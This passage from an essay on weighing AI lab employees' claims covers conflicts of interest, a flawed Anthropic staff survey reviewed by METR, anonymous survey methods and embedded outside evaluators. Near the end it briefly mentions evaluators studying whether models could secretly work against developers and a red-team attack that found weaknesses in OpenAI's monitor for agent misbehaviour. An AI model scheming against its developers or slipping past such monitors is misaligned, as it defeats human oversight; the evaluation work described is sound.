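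A reader worried that influencing national policy was an even more alarming role for Karnofsky, since he might be among the ten people who would lose the most money if the world paused AI development. The reader asked whether the couple would sell their Anthropic shares. Karnofsky answered that his wife had no current plan to sell all of them, and that the decision was hers. The shares carried voting rights, so selling or donating them could affect who controlled the company. He also thought a sale wouldn't help much, because nobody married to Anthropic's president could claim to be impartial.

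Karnofsky told people to weigh his conflict of interest for themselves and judge his arguments on their merits. He added that he had said publicly that the world would pause AI development if it were up to him, and that almost all the measures he advocated would lower the value of the shares, if they affected it at all. But he had promoted responsible scaling policies, which companies write for themselves, and a critic could say that these cost Anthropic less than the laws they might delay. In reply to a similar doubt, he said that voluntary commitments were not enough and that regulation should almost certainly end up stricter.

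Disclosing a conflict of interest can make advice worse. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) asked people to estimate the value of coins in a jar that they saw only briefly and from a distance. Each received advice from someone who had looked more closely. Some advisers earned more if the estimate was accurate, and others earned more if it was high. Advisers paid for high estimates gave even higher figures when they knew that the estimators had been told about their pay. The estimators discounted the advice, but not by enough to offset the extra exaggeration.

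The advisers may have felt free to exaggerate because they had given fair warning, or they may have raised their figures because they expected the estimators to lower them. A lab employee could exaggerate for either reason. Suppose an employee who has disclosed her shares argues harder for her company, so that the lab's influence now turns three quarters of would-be "no" answers into "yes". A "yes" should then take Maya to only 33%. If Maya makes the usual adjustment and stops at 37%, she trusts the employee too much, despite knowing about the shares.

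The experiment is an imperfect guide to people like Carlsmith and Karnofsky. Its advisers were strangers with no reputation to protect, and it measured what they told others, not what they privately believed. Carlsmith and Karnofsky each disclosed an interest but also stated conclusions that would be bad for Anthropic's business, and readers can hold them to those statements. Maya can tell which way to adjust for a bare "I own shares in the company", but not how far.

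Employees can go beyond disclosing their interests by making written commitments that outsiders can check. One Anthropic employee wrote down, mostly before he joined, what would make him quit. His list included a severe or wilful violation of the company's responsible scaling policy, and the abolition, without a good replacement, of the trust that appoints some of its directors. He also resolved not to count his pay or his pledged donations as a reason to stay. Outsiders could see whether the trust still existed. But he would also leave if he came to think that Anthropic was bad for the world, and that condition offers little protection against bias, because working there may have changed the judgment it relies on.

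### Surveys, markets and time away

If Maya could see the anonymous opinions of a lab's whole staff, she wouldn't have to guess how typical a spokesman or a dissenter is. Anthropic surveyed 16 of its staff in early 2026 about Claude Opus 4.6, mainly to find out whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher. A "yes" would have counted towards placing the model at a level that requires stricter safeguards. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) describes what went wrong with the survey.

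Staff were told in the survey's introduction that the survey was one of the main inputs for deciding whether the model had reached that level. The most important question was in a table about capabilities "we don't expect to see" within three months. The lowest probability anyone could choose was "less than 50%", so someone who thought the chance was 1% had to give the same answer as someone who thought it was 45%. Five of the 16 gave a more worrying answer. Anthropic then contacted those five individually and reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. One of the five, however, had never directly answered the question.

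METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed the five hard, but it saw only summaries of the conversations. Even polite follow-ups skew a result if only one side receives them. Suppose two people misread the question and answered too high, while two others misread it and answered too low. Contacting only those with high answers would correct the first two mistakes and leave the other two in the results.

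These flaws would make employees' views of AI look more modest than they are, the opposite of hype. The answers that suit a company can therefore depend on the question, since investors like powerful models but a finding of dangerous capability brings extra obligations. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but mostly because of other evidence, including its own tests. It recommended a larger sample, neutral wording, and letting people state any percentage.

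An outside organisation could protect staff better than the company can. It could ask each employee to toss a coin in private, say "yes" if it lands heads, and answer truthfully if it lands tails. Suppose it asks 200 employees whether their company makes a catastrophe more likely, and 140 say "yes". About 100 of them said "yes" because they tossed heads. The other 40 were among the 100 or so who answered truthfully, so roughly 40% of staff believe it. No individual "yes" reveals that person's opinion. The survey would show what employees think when they don't have to fear for their jobs, but not whether working at the lab had biased them.

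Internal prediction markets give employees a reason to correct colleagues who are too hopeful, as employees at Google eventually did. These markets suit questions that will have an early and public answer, such as whether a model will pass a given test by March. They don't suit the question of whether the company has made the world safer, because bets on it could never be settled.

Time away from a lab can help if it brings an employee into contact with people who disagree. An Anthropic engineer who spends a three-month break in San Francisco, seeing friends from OpenAI, may hear much the same opinions as before. Spending those months with sceptical academics in another country would test her views better, particularly if she had to explain her reasons without revealing anything secret. If she couldn't persuade anyone, she would learn how much of her confidence depended on private evidence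 or on colleagues who agreed with her.

### Evaluators inside the labs

Outside evaluators can check claims that the public would otherwise have to take on employees' word. Until recently, the labs controlled what these evaluators published. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post about its tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, as METR (2026) disclosed in June. Anthropic had a general right to veto METR's review of its staff survey, but it neither used the veto nor removed any text.

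In September 2026, Anthropic pledged to admit embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside the company with roughly the same access as employees. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

The first evaluator Anthropic named was Accenture, a consulting firm with which it already ran a joint business group. Anthropic pays for the work directly. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that a group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the lab they assess. Accenture doesn't meet that standard, and its staff would be judging a client, like the auditors in the accounting experiment.

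Anthropic's agreement with METR is much stronger. Six METR employees have company computers, office space and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. The METR employees can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models. Anthropic says it can't veto their findings about risks, incidents and its own practices. It can demand narrow redactions, which METR may question in public without revealing the redacted material. Other evaluators have weaker terms. For example, SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, still needs approval to publish.

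These terms resulted from hard bargaining. Reuters had reported earlier the same week that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. The companies still choose their evaluators.

OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November 2026, promising them "deep access" to its internal models and systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Each organisation has a limited task. For example, METR will examine misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Apollo will study whether models could secretly work against their developers.

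In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi welcomed the choice of organisations but concluded that their access was nothing like an employee's. Apollo's team of six will stay for four months, and Transluce's first assessment lasts six weeks. None of the four organisations will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, though Apollo may say when OpenAI has refused to confirm something.

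Safety researchers told NPR that OpenAI's new safety programme fell far short of the promise (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, complained that none of the four evaluators could read the company's internal messages and that only two seemed free to talk to employees (HeadTopics' fuller copy of the NPR report, 2026). If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before they discuss anything substantial. OpenAI replied that the industry has no standards for such work yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

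Rules about who may talk matter more because OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been METR's technical contact during the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote that their former colleagues had become afraid to speak openly and no longer knew which kinds of work with outsiders could get them fired. OpenAI defended the dismissals as a response to a "breach of trust" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026).

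Evaluators have found problems that a company's own staff missed. In October 2026, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its AI agents for misbehaviour, and found several new weaknesses. An OpenAI engineer might sincerely have called that system reliable, but the test was a better guide than her opinion, however little money or company loyalty had influenced her.

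A good evaluator gives Maya a second opinion based on some of the same private evidence. Suppose a lab employee's "yes" has brought her estimate to 37%, and an evaluator as reliable as the independent expert examines the models separately and also says "yes". Her estimate should rise to 61%. If the evaluator only asked the employee what the test results meant and repeated the answer, her estimate should stay at 37%.
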